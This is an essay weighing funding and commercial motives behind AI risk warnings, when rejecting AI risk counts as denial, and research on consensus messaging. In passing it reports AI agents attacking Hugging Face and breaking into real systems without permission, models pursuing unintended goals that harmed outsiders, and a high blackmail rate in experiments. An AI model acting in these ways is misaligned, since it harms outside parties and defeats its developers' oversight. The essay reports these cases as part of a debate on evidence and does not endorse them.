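David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, blames public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of rich donors and the groups they support. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces his figures to the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who says a few philanthropists have put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. Most of these donors belong to the effective altruism movement, which looks for ways to do the most good with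 a given amount of money. Weiss-Blatt's earlier estimate, in Techdirt's *2023*, was $500 million.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest donor to AI safety. It mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, whose figures are often best guesses, lists roughly $550 million in AI safety grants for 2025, about $400 million of it from Coefficient. In 2026 Coefficient expected to give about $1 billion for AI from the couple's foundation alone, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post by one of its staff.

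The same post supports the first premise. Besides considering applications, Coefficient's staff look for gaps in the field, recruit founders and help them set up new organisations. A researcher who thinks the risk is negligible has few comparable jobs to apply for. Donors can therefore fill a field with people who worry about the risk without changing anyone's mind.

Funding explains why the field is so large and so united, but not why anyone began to worry. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, decades before Open Philanthropy made its first AI grants in 2015. Google employed Hinton for the decade before his warning. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that wealthy people agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it."

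Sacks's evidence that the donors have changed public opinion is weak. He cites an international survey in which 83 percent of people in China said AI's benefits outweigh its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. But the survey found similarly low figures in Canada (40 percent) and the Netherlands (36 percent), which have received far less of the donors' money. Adelstein also notes that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the donors' main concern.

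The donors did help fund the most cited survey of AI researchers. Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* records a grant of $345,000 in August 2023, two months before Grace's team sent out its invitations. Open Philanthropy lists six grants to AI Impacts, including this one, totalling about $1.5 million. Both the funder and AI Impacts were already worried about AI.

The money may help to explain why Grace's survey asked about extinction at all, but there are reasons to doubt that it produced the 5 percent median that alarmed people cite. Participants got the same $50 whatever they answered, and Grace's team published results that campaigners would rather not quote, such as the 68 percent who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Open Philanthropy also helped to pay for the forecasting tournament in which superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.38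 percent, the figure that sceptics cite, so the donor can't have dictated both results.

Funding can skew personal estimates of the risk more easily than experimental results. If a donor has filled a field with people who give a high p(doom), agreement among them is weak evidence that the risk is high. The donor's money matters far less for emergent misalignment, an experimental result that researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere have reproduced for themselves.

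Some of the donors also have ties to the companies their grantees watch. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that its director, Holden Karnofsky, was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who is now president of Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another large donor to AI safety, were early investors in Anthropic.

These ties will probably get closer. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, quotes an estimate that OpenAI's and Anthropic's shareholders could put about $370 billion into philanthropy once the companies go public. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that if scrutiny of AI companies comes to depend on their share prices, a crash would cut the budget for it. Coefficient gave that grant to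 Redwood Research, one of whose scientists investigated the attack on Hugging Face alongside METR. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that the organization is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

Donors whose wealth depends on AI companies have a motive to fund reassurance about AI risk, but Sacks accuses them of funding alarm. Either could happen, and nobody can tell which from the size of the grants.

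### What AI companies stand to gain

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the tobacco industry. He writes for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decisions. In December 1953 the heads of American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence on smoking by calling for more research. He thinks AI companies have found a better strategy, which is to draw attention away from present harm and towards "potential threats". Politicians then worry about extinction, he argues, and forget about discrimination and deepfakes.

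Some of the history fits the claim that warnings about AI risk serve commercial interests. Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in the same month he registered a new AI company. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction, then praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had agreed to in the United States.

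Other parts fit the evidence less well. Kayser-Bril says American government documents from around 2016 never listed the collapse of society among AI's risks, but a White House report from October of that year describes a scenario in which superintelligent machines leave humans powerless or extinct, though it advised policymakers not to worry about this yet. The final European AI Act also includes special duties for companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, which were not in the Commission's first draft, written before the extinction warnings.

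Kayser-Bril's comparison with nuclear power is awkward for his argument. He observes that the nuclear industry always played down the chance of a catastrophe. If frightening people were an obvious way to make money, other dangerous industries would presumably have tried it. AlgorithmWatch itself also says that it takes the long-term risks of AI seriously.

Sacks alleged a different motive in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture occurs when rules meant to control an industry end up serving the companies in it. For example, a large company can afford safety tests that would ruin a start-up. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor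 accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The investor Reid Hoffman called the company "one of the good guys", but his firm owns part of Anthropic, as Fortune (2025) notes, which makes his praise weaker evidence.

After the warnings of September 2026, critics on the left and right made the charge again. *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid* (Ahmed, 2026) accuses the companies of using unproven warnings to restrict smaller rivals. Sacks asked why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down, and *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) considers the question unanswerable. But Coxon had already given one answer, which is that companies fear their rivals would carry on. Another is that an agreement among rivals to hold back their products could break antitrust law.

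EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) lists more specific advantages. A slowdown could delay stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders' bill to ban superintelligence. Limits on chip exports could keep Chinese competitors behind. The companies could also earn back some of what they have spent. If their models had stopped improving, they could use safety as an excuse. METR's measurements count against that last suggestion, since they showed Anthropic's models improving faster than before.

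The companies also have reasons to play the danger down, because they want customers, staff and permission to build data centres. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group on the other side. In 2023 Meta stood to gain from AI as much as its rivals did, yet none of its leaders signed the statement on extinction. Critics can explain this by self-interest too, because Meta was giving its models away and rules on their release would have hurt it. But if self-interest can explain any statement a company might make, it is a poor reason to reject a particular one.

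In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that a law can suit both idealists and profiteers. Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists out of principle and the bootleggers because the bans brought them business. The bootleggers' profits are a good reason to check the details of the law, but they don't show that the Baptists were insincere or wrong about alcohol. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes a "morally binding" commitment that AI executives signed at a White House lunch on 29 September 2026. It leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to punish them. Anyone who suspects the companies of seeking weak rules will find better evidence in that commitment than in their warnings about AI risk.

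### If the companies' emails leaked

Supran's comparison of private and public statements suggests how to test these theories.

| In private | In public | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is serious | The danger is small | Concealment, as at Exxon |
| The danger is small | The danger is serious | Marketing or regulatory capture |
| The danger is serious | The danger is serious | Sincere belief |

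Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made a little of the evidence public. In May 2015, before the company existed, Sam Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman had no product to advertise at the time, so the email suggests that he sincerely believed this and was also very ambitious.

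OpenAI's lobbying looks worse. In 2022 it told European officials that GPT-3, its main language model, was not in itself a high-risk system, and argued against treating all general-purpose models as high-risk. *Time* published the document in June 2023, shortly after Altman toured the world calling for regulation. The two positions are compatible, since he was calling for rules on much more powerful future systems. But this combination is also roughly what Kayser-Bril accuses the industry of.

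Internal emails could not prove the warnings right, even if they showed that the people giving them were sincere. Supran's team could check Exxon's projections against measured temperatures, but a private p(doom), or estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, is no easier to check than a public one. Internal forecasts of what models will be able to do and complete records of how often they misbehave would be more useful.

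### Climate sceptics turn to AI

Watts Up With That?, a website that has disputed mainstream climate science since 2006, took up AI within days of Coxon's resignation. *Why the AI Merchants of Doom are Dead Wrong* (Worrall, 2026) borrows its title from *Merchants of Doubt*, Oreskes and Erik Conway's book about scientists who defended tobacco and fossil fuels. Worrall's summary is that "Hacking a weak computer system does not equal global doomsday." This is true, and it concerns evidence rather than anyone's motives.

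In October, Watts Up With That? turned to the subject of funding. *Much of the AI-will-kill-us-all scare is driven by a charity movement* (2026) declares that funding a campaign for global governance of AI "is not altruism; it is crazy." That may be a fair opinion of the policy, but it does not address whether the danger is real.

On 4 December 2026, Watts Up With That? published a guest article with a very different message. *Why Do Governments Hype the Risk of Climate Change* argues that national interests push governments away from the scientific assessments, "on climate towards alarm, on AI towards dismissal." Its debunking argument is only about politicians, and it treats the scientists' assessments as the standard from which governments depart, an unusual concession for a site that has spent twenty years attacking the IPCC.

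The AI half of the argument has some support. Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China, as EconoTimes notes, and that fear isn't evidence either way about whether AI is safe. The climate half is much weaker. Some European governments may well exaggerate, but national interests don't push all governments toward alarm. Trump told the United Nations in 2025 that climate change was a con job, and oil exporters have tried for decades to soften the IPCC's summaries.

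Dismissing Worrall's views on AI because his site is wrong about the climate would be just as poor an argument. He may habitually reject warnings of any kind, in which case his rejection of the one about AI is weak evidence against it, but that habit doesn't make the warning true.

### Witnesses who pay a price

Others besides Hinton and Coxon have given something up to speak freely about AI. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after a public outcry, but a donor's grant does not explain why he was willing to lose the shares.

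Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". If he were right, the resignation would lose much of its value as evidence, because a witness who is compensated has given up nothing. The suggestion can be checked. To support it, Sacks would need to show who paid Coxon or planned the announcement with him, and that Coxon's unvested shares were not a real loss.

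Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026) complains that the 1,134 people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" call for restraint just as their companies' share listings are about to make many of them rich. But a slowdown could lower the price of those shares, so signing went somewhat against their interests. It would have done so more if the letter had called for an immediate slowdown.

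Counting resignations would be a mistake because they come from only one side. An engineer who concludes that AI is dangerous can quit in protest and make the news, while one who concludes that it is safe keeps working. The equivalent among sceptics is someone who depends on the safety donors and argues that the risk is small. The philosopher David Thorstad, who criticises common estimates of existential risk, used to work at an Oxford institute that Open Philanthropy supported. He explained his doubts on the podcast *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, whose hosts said they had started the show with a grant from effective altruists. If Kokotajlo deserves extra credit for speaking against his interests, Thorstad deserves some too.

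### Signs of independence

Few people will ever see an AI company's emails, but several signs of independence are easier to check.

| What to check | A good sign | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the researchers name their funders | Thorstad's hosts mentioned their grant on air | Soon left his out of at least eleven papers |
| Whether others can redo the work | AI Impacts published the code for its survey analysis | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |
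| Whether the payer has financed unwelcome results | Koch's foundation paid for Muller's temperature record | A donor's grantees always agree with it |
| Whether people with other paymasters find the same thing | Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | One company's figures support every forecast |
| Whether the researchers could survive losing the payer | Income from several unconnected sources | One donor or company provides most of the budget |

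The first row is the easiest to satisfy and the least informative, since a researcher can disclose a grant and still be biased by it. The second is the most useful. AI Impacts put the code for its reanalysis of the 2023 survey online in December 2024, so a critic who thinks the 5 percent median reflects the donor's wishes can look in the code for choices that skewed the result.

Coefficient could go further and deliberately do what Koch's foundation did for the temperature record, by paying a capable sceptic to redo one of the studies its grantees rely on, such as a survey of AI researchers or a test of misbehaviour in ordinary use. The sceptic would choose the questions, and both sides would agree in advance to publish the results, whatever they were. At $345,000, another survey would cost less than a thousandth of what Coefficient expected to spend on AI in 2026.

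## When rejecting a risk counts as denial

In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman remembers his fury in 2006, when Al Gore's climate film came out and people on the right refused to accept its evidence. He now thinks progressives like himself are treating AI the same way. "The deniers are us," he writes. Calling someone a denier is more serious than calling them wrong, because people usually stop arguing with someone they consider a denier and try to expose them instead.

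### What the word means

Diethelm and McKee (2009), in *Denialism*, take their definition from Mark and Chris Hoofnagle, a physiologist and a lawyer. Denialists use "rhetorical arguments to give the appearance of legitimate debate where there is none", and their goal is to reject something on which scientists have reached a consensus. The definition requires both, so it excludes people who argue badly about an open question and dissenters who challenge a consensus with good evidence, as Barry Marshall did when he blamed bacteria for stomach ulcers.

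When scholars of climate politics write about denial, they often mean organised campaigns. The book chapter *Climate Change Denial* (2025) covers individuals, businesses and governments, but gives special attention to the fossil fuel industry and the conservative think tanks it has used to promote doubt.

People can also reject a true claim out of doubt, disagreement or ignorance. A doubter hasn't decided and can say what evidence would help. Someone who disagrees has reasons that others can examine, and someone who is ignorant hasn't seen the evidence. Often it's only possible to tell these apart from denial by how people respond to new evidence. In 2024 several prominent believers in a flat Earth flew to Antarctica to see whether the Sun stays up for 24 hours there, which most flat-Earth theories can't explain. They saw that it does, and some of them publicly changed their minds. Other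 believers, who hadn't gone, decided that the footage was a hoax and the travellers were plants.

Some scholars would rather use the word "denial" less. Pearce (2013), in *Families of climate scepticism I*, calls it an often inaccurate name for climate scepticism, because sceptics make many different arguments. Contessa (2025), in *Science Denial*, goes further and argues that the term lumps together different phenomena, and that perhaps none of them justifies all the alarm about science denial.

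### Five traits of denialism

Diethelm and McKee, who both work in public health, list five traits.

| Trait | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy claims | Scientists agree because they are plotting, and peer review exists to silence dissent | Tobacco companies blamed research on smoking on an "anti-smoking industry" |
| Fake experts | People whose views contradict established knowledge pose as authorities on it | In 1998 the American Petroleum Institute planned to recruit scientists who shared its views |
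| Selective evidence | One unusual paper outweighs all the others | Opponents of vaccines cite a study of 12 children, although 10 of its 13 authors retracted the suggested link to autism |
| Impossible demands | No evidence that anyone could collect would be enough | Climate deniers complain that no accurate temperature records exist from before the thermometer |
| Faulty logic | Straw men, red herrings and false choices | If passive smoking may not cause breast cancer, it causes no disease at all |

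An impossible demand for evidence can look like a high standard. In the early 1990s the cigarette company Philip Morris promoted a code of good practice for studies of disease. Under the code, an odds ratio of 2 or less would have counted as weak evidence of a cause. An odds ratio compares the odds of a disease among people exposed to something with the odds among people who aren't. For passive smoking and lung cancer the ratio is about 1.2 to 1.3, so researchers following the code would have dismissed the link however many studies found it.

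Nearly everyone quotes selectively at times, so a single trait proves little. Diethelm and McKee reserve the term for people who use some or all of the five traits "in a concerted way". They acknowledge that real conspiracies occur, but do not believe that one could include an entire scientific community.

They think ordinary debate fails with denialists, because it requires both sides to consider the evidence as a whole and accept the rules of logic. They advise scientists to stop debating the subject and instead expose the denialists' tactics, though they don't want to silence anyone. This makes sense for the claim that smoking is harmless, but it would be a serious mistake with a critic who turned out to be right. They also note that some people compare these cases to Holocaust denial, so "denialist" carries a moral judgment that "sceptic" doesn't.

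### Trend, cause and harm

The German climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf, quoted in SourceWatch's *Stefan Rahmstorf*, sorts climate sceptics into three groups by what they reject. Trend sceptics deny that the planet is warming, attribution sceptics accept the warming but think its causes are natural, and impact sceptics consider it harmless or even beneficial.

The evidence against these positions differs in strength. Measurements from ocean floats and weather stations refute the trend sceptics' position, and the cooling of the upper stratosphere is strong evidence against blaming the Sun. Impact sceptics are right that extra carbon dioxide helps many plants grow, but wrong if they conclude that warming is harmless overall. Someone who expects only moderate damage, however, is taking a side in a dispute economists haven't settled.

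Rahmstorf adds that the camps quarrel with one another, sometimes ferociously. When Bregman accuses sceptics of moving the goalposts, he overlooks the possibility that different sceptics hold different views. On climate, he describes a retreat from "it isn't warming" to "it isn't us", then to "it won't be that bad", and then to "it's China's fault". On AI, he sees a similar retreat from calling language models "stochastic parrots", which only imitate text, to saying that they can't reason, then that no serious business uses them, and then that the whole industry is a bubble. A person who makes each of these claims in turn, and gives one up only when it becomes untenable, is behaving like a denier, but four people who each make one claim and stick to it haven't retreated from anything.

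### How the charge reached AI

In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, considered whether people might use scepticism about superintelligence as a political tool. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which is meant to improve understanding, from politicised scepticism, which serves some other goal, such as avoiding regulation. Tobacco companies had developed the second kind in the 1950s. Baum found no comparable campaign about AI. A survey had found 45 projects to build AGI, and only two dismissed the risks. But he saw hints of political motives. AI researchers had lost funding in the 1970s after the field failed to deliver on grand promises, so some had reason to play down talk of superintelligence in case it led to further cuts.

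Baum thought a campaign of this kind could work unusually well. Many AI experts also build AI, as if the agronomists who grow tobacco also studied whether it causes cancer. Some AI companies also run the platforms where people get their news. And the uncertainty could last a long time, because intelligence has nothing like the simple physics of greenhouse gases. Baum didn't assume the sceptics were wrong, and he acknowledged that companies might instead voice concern to look responsible. By 2026 the industry was doing both, with some investors and executives funding opposition to strict AI laws while others warned of extinction.

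His distinction is hard to apply because it depends on motives, which outsiders rarely see. The five traits are easier to check, since they appear in what people say.

In 2023 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was looking for a name for people who dismiss the danger from AI. He wanted it to be as short and catchy as "doomer" and to imply the same level of respect. Readers on LessWrong suggested "Vroomers", "Sunnysiders" and "AI maniacs". Another suggested "deniers", which started an argument.

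One side held that rejecting the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction was irrational for anyone who had followed AI and heard the standard arguments. The statement says only that the risk should be a priority, not that humanity is doomed, and on that question AI seemed quite similar to climate change. The other side accepted the statement but disagreed that rejecting it was irrational. They argued that climate scientists had trillions of data points or more, enough to persuade even a very sceptical person, while AI researchers had perhaps a hundred. With so little evidence, people's conclusions would depend mostly on what they already believed.

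Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, makes the second position more precise:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose one person initially gives a claim a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, and another gives it 1 in 10.

| Starting probability | After evidence with a strength of 10 | After evidence with a strength of 1,000,000 |
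|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 53% | 99.999% |

The two still disagree after seeing the weaker evidence, and neither has made a mistake. Both are almost certain once they have seen the stronger evidence, and anyone who has seen it and still says 1 percent needs a very good explanation. Evidence about the cause of global warming is of the stronger kind. No one has shown that the evidence for extinction from AI is nearly as strong.

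The number of data points is only a rough guide to the strength of evidence, because even a trillion readings from one faulty thermometer would be unreliable. The argument that rejecting the statement is irrational has another weakness. Someone could accept every fact about AI and still reject the statement because they would rather spend the money on pandemics.

A later LessWrong post discussed denial of AI's abilities rather than its dangers. Its author feared that the public might come to deny abilities that nobody familiar with AI disputes, mainly out of dislike for the technology. The author admitted that the evidence was weak. In one example, Reddit users had dismissed genuine footage of Chinese humanoid robots as AI-generated.

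In reply, a reader described two groups in denial: progressives who consider AI doom a distraction from politics, and accelerationists who see AI only as a way to empower people. The reader suggested a possible third, people who expect technical limits or a burst bubble to prevent superintelligence. Members of this last group are making a forecast that may be right, so they don't belong on the list unless they ignore evidence. Another reader pointed out that to most people, the LessWrong community looks like a small group with a fringe belief.

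An earlier LessWrong post, *Capabilities Denial*, had already proposed the term "capabilities denial" for people who claim that AI systems are much less powerful than they are. GPT-4 wrote most of the post from a user's prompt. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, Mounk complains about coverage in outlets such as the *New York Times* and NPR, where he sees three degrees of "AI denialism", beginning with articles that dismiss AI as incompetent. "AI denier" has a less settled meaning than "climate denier", because it can refer to someone who underrates chatbots or to someone who doesn't expect AI to end the world.

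### What an AI sceptic can doubt

A version of Rahmstorf's division helps separate these meanings. His attribution sceptics have no counterpart in AI, because nobody doubts that people build the systems. But sceptics may doubt what AI can do, whether it is dangerous, how urgent the danger is, or whether a proposed remedy would work.

| Doubt about | What the evidence has settled | What remains open |
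|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI systems can write working software and solve mathematical problems that defeated specialists | Whether they will lead to superintelligence |
| Danger | Some models have pursued goals their developers did not intend, and have harmed outsiders | Whether this could end in extinction |
| Urgency | AI systems already do part of the work of AI research | Whether progress will become explosive, and when |
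| Remedy | Very little | Whether governments should pause AI, test it or leave it alone |

Doubt about remedies is rarely denial, because it involves values and predictions about politics. Each of the other rows contains something a person could deny and something a person could reasonably doubt.

### A flat denial of what AI can do

Suppose someone insists in December 2026 that AI systems only repeat their training data, and that every report of a mathematical discovery is company marketing. Other mathematicians can check a proof without trusting the company whose system found it, so the claim about marketing requires all of them to be colluding. When asked for evidence, this person cites a chatbot's silly mistakes from 2023. When shown newer results, they reply that the system doesn't "really" understand mathematics, but can't name any test that would show that it did. It is fair to call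 this denial, because it uses a conspiracy claim, selective evidence and an impossible demand to reject something that experts can verify.

The charge of denial would have been unfair to the linguist Noam Chomsky in March 2023, when he called ChatGPT and similar systems a "lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching", as Bregman quotes him. Chomsky was interpreting systems that often failed at simple reasoning, and most of the achievements on Bregman's list came later.

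Many of the people who annoy Bregman aren't deniers either. He describes sceptics who asked ChatGPT for a limerick in 2023, got a bad one and never tried it again. They don't know what current models can do, and an afternoon with one might change that. His example of a viral MIT study is similar. Headlines said that 95 percent of companies' AI pilots had failed, but according to Bregman, that figure included the 80 percent of companies that had never run a pilot. Of every 100 companies, then, 20 ran a pilot and 5 of those succeeded, or one in four. Readers who repeated the headline made an honest mistake, but an activist who knew about the error and kept quoting the 95 percent would be using evidence selectively.

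### A reasoned argument against alarm

*The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that superintelligence is only a matter of time and that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1 percent chance of it arriving within five years. In a January 2026 reply, the commenter fergusq challenges first this probability and then the conclusion drawn from it. Fergusq argues that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many future decades, so the chance for any particular decade should start out very small.

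This is a weak argument, because decades aren't interchangeable. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI this decade, and their systems are improving quickly. If someone bought nine tenths of the tickets in a raffle, it would be odd to give every ticket holder the same chance of winning. But the comment has none of the marks of denial. It quotes the claims it rejects, gives reasons that others can attack, and doesn't accuse anyone of plotting. It also disputes a forecast rather than an established fact. Readers of the forum, many of whom worry about AI, gave it a score of 23, so they apparently found it worth reading.

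The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted that the danger was urgent. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023), he argued that existential risks from AI wouldn't be sudden, so people would see them coming and have time to change course. Both sides could cite the attack on Hugging Face, as is normal when a question is open. Brooks's critics could point out that OpenAI learned of it only afterwards, and his supporters could point out that people found out within days and restricted the model.

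The critics who say that nobody knows how to build AGI are harder to classify, because they wrongly claimed there was no evidence that AI systems could work out how to build it. But one false statement in a long argument isn't a concerted attempt to mislead, and they named the paper they were disputing so that readers could look it up. They were overconfident, and their opponents can say so without calling them deniers.

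### A message from a lobbyist

Suppose a trade group for AI companies tells a parliamentary committee that a billionaire-funded "doomer" network invented stories about agents attacking real systems. The group sends a scientist who has never studied such incidents to say that no AI system has ever acted against its developers' wishes. It then argues that parliament shouldn't require any tests until someone proves that AI will cause extinction.

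| Trait | In this message |
|---|---|
| Conspiracy claims | A secret network made up the incidents |
| Fake experts | The scientist has no relevant knowledge |
| Selective evidence | The group ignores OpenAI's own account of the attack |
| Impossible demands | Nobody could prove extinction before it happened |
| Faulty logic | Either AI will kill everyone or it needs no tests |

This message counts as denial because it rejects documented events and uses all five traits to do so. The group could have argued that the same tests would cost too much or find too little, which would have opposed them without denying anything. Companies are entitled to argue for their interests, and they are sometimes right about what a law would do.

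The nearest real example is milder and comes from David Sacks, a government adviser instead of a lobbyist. Sacks has referred to a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which Fortune describes as an alleged plot. The phrase resembles the tobacco companies' "anti-smoking industry", which Diethelm and McKee cite as an example of inversionism, their name for a conspiracy theory in which people attribute their own characteristics and motives to their opponents. Sacks also compared polls in China and the United States selectively.

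Yet the donors and their grants are real, and Sacks was making a claim about public opinion, not about whether models misbehave. In his message he argues the way deniers do, but he doesn't reject a settled finding about AI. He would be rejecting one if he used the alleged plot to dismiss the Hugging Face attack.

### Does the word assume the answer?

Critics of the label object that it assumes what its users need to prove. After the AI executive Louis Rosenberg published an article on "the rise of AI denialism", Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (2026) replied that calling people denialists lets the accuser avoid having to "grapple with the other person's views". Mind Matters belongs to the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design as an alternative to evolution and has itself been accused of denialism. Its objection is still a good one when the subject is extinction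 from AI, because calling LeCun a denier treats a dispute among leading researchers as if it were over.

Defenders of the word "denial" reply that some claims about AI are no longer in dispute. Companies have published accounts of their own models breaking into real systems without permission, so this claim doesn't depend on assumptions about the future. If critics could never call it denial to reject such facts, a trade group could dismiss the incidents as inventions and present this as one more opinion in a debate.

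But people who warn about AI can misuse the settled facts by moving from one row of the table to another, or from the middle column to the last. Someone who shows that AI can solve hard mathematical problems has refuted the claim that it is a parrot, but hasn't shown that it will kill anyone. If they then call everyone who doubts extinction a "denier", they are treating extinction as settled because a different question is. They can also display some of the five traits. They are being selective if they quote the 96 percent blackmail rate without mentioning that the researchers had closed off the alternatives, and they are alleging a conspiracy if they assume that every sceptic works for the industry.

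### A rule for fair use

Before calling someone a denier, the accuser should be able to name the specific claim that person denies. It should be a claim that nearly all qualified people accept on published evidence, or that outsiders can check for themselves. The person should also have seen that evidence and shown several of the five traits in response, instead of answering it.

By this rule, "denies" is a fair word for someone who rejects the claim that AI agents attacked Hugging Face. It isn't fair for someone who rejects the claim that AI will probably cause extinction, because there is no consensus on that claim, and "thinks it unlikely" would be more accurate. The accuser also has to show people the evidence first, so those who are merely out of date don't count as deniers.

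What counts as denial can change as evidence accumulates. In 1900 Knut Ångström had a good experimental reason to doubt that more carbon dioxide would warm the planet, so he was not a denier. Someone who repeats his objection today does not have that excuse, because physicists have since explained what he missed. If researchers one day measure misalignment in ordinary use as thoroughly as others have measured ocean temperature, the results will make either some currently reasonable doubts about AI risk or some of the warnings much harder to defend.

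## What happens when the public is told that experts agree

Campaigners quote the 97 percent figure for climate science in the hope of persuading people who will never study the evidence themselves. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* explains why this might work. People often look to experts for guidance, prefer the combined judgement of several experts, and take agreement as a sign that a claim is correct. The paper recommends the tactic only "when a scientific consensus exists". Researchers have no consensus on extinction from AI, but people who warn about it cite experts in much the same way. The climate experiments give some idea of how much this could persuade the public.

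### The gateway belief model

Telling the public how many experts agree, in order to change beliefs or support for policy, is known as consensus messaging. The leading theory of how it works is the gateway belief model, which has three steps:

1. People who learn how many scientists agree raise their own estimate of the agreement.
2. They then become surer that the climate is changing and that humans are the cause, and they worry more.
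3. Those changes make them more willing to support action.

*The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) reported the first experimental test. The researchers questioned 1,104 Americans before and after showing most of them one of eleven versions of a message about the scientific consensus, such as a sentence or a pie chart. A control group saw no message. The message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

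The later steps were much weaker. Each additional point of perceived agreement was associated with only a 0.15-point increase in belief that humans are the cause. Multiplying the coefficients along every path in the model implies that the 12.8-point increase in perceived agreement raised belief in a human cause by about 1.9 points, worry by 1.3 points and support for action by half a point.

Even the half point is uncertain, because the researchers could randomly assign the message but not worry. If someone grew more worried during the survey for another reason, and more supportive of action as a result, their answers would also appear to confirm the third step.

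### Small effects in 27 countries

Most early experiments took place in the United States, but Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, recruited 10,527 people on six continents. Before seeing any message, participants underestimated the agreement among climate scientists by an average of about 12 percentage points. One group then read that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, and another read an unrelated text.

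The table gives each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. The last column converts d into the chance that a random person who read the message scores higher than a random person who didn't, assuming each group's answers follow a bell curve. If the message had no effect, that chance would be 50 percent.

| Outcome | Cohen's d | Chance that the reader scores higher |
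|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 | 63% |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 53% |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 51% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

The effect on support is too small to distinguish from zero. Two earlier meta-analyses found a similar pattern. The participants weren't typical of their countries, since 68 percent had a university degree and 82 percent lived in cities. But the effects on belief and worry were about the same size across countries.

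A third group also read that 88 percent of IPCC authors consider climate change a crisis, but this made no further difference to worry or support. Participants had already guessed that figure fairly accurately, so they had little to learn from it.

The wording of the message also matters. *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement* (Myers, Maibach and colleagues, 2015) found that Americans gave higher estimates of scientific agreement after reading it as a number than after reading a description in words.

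### Kahan's objection

The legal scholar Dan Kahan has long argued that people's political identity determines how they receive such messages. In a 2011 study, he and his colleagues found that people were more willing to accept a well-qualified scientist as an expert when the scientist's conclusion fit their values. On this view, a conservative who hears the 97 percent figure may decide that the scientists are biased, or even become more doubtful. Kahan also pointed out that years of publicity for the consensus had barely changed public opinion.

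The experiments count against the idea that the message backfires. Republicans raised their estimates of agreement more than Democrats did in the 2015 study, and right-leaning participants raised theirs slightly more than left-leaning ones in the 27-country study, probably because people on the right started with lower estimates and had more room to move. In reply to the point about publicity, van der Linden and colleagues argue that past campaigns reached too few people and had to compete with misinformation. In 2014 only 12 percent of Americans put the agreement at 90 percent or more. *The gateway (mis)belief model* (Logemann, Rode and colleagues, 2025) adds some support to this reply by showing that misleading claims lower people's estimates of agreement and, through them, support for action.

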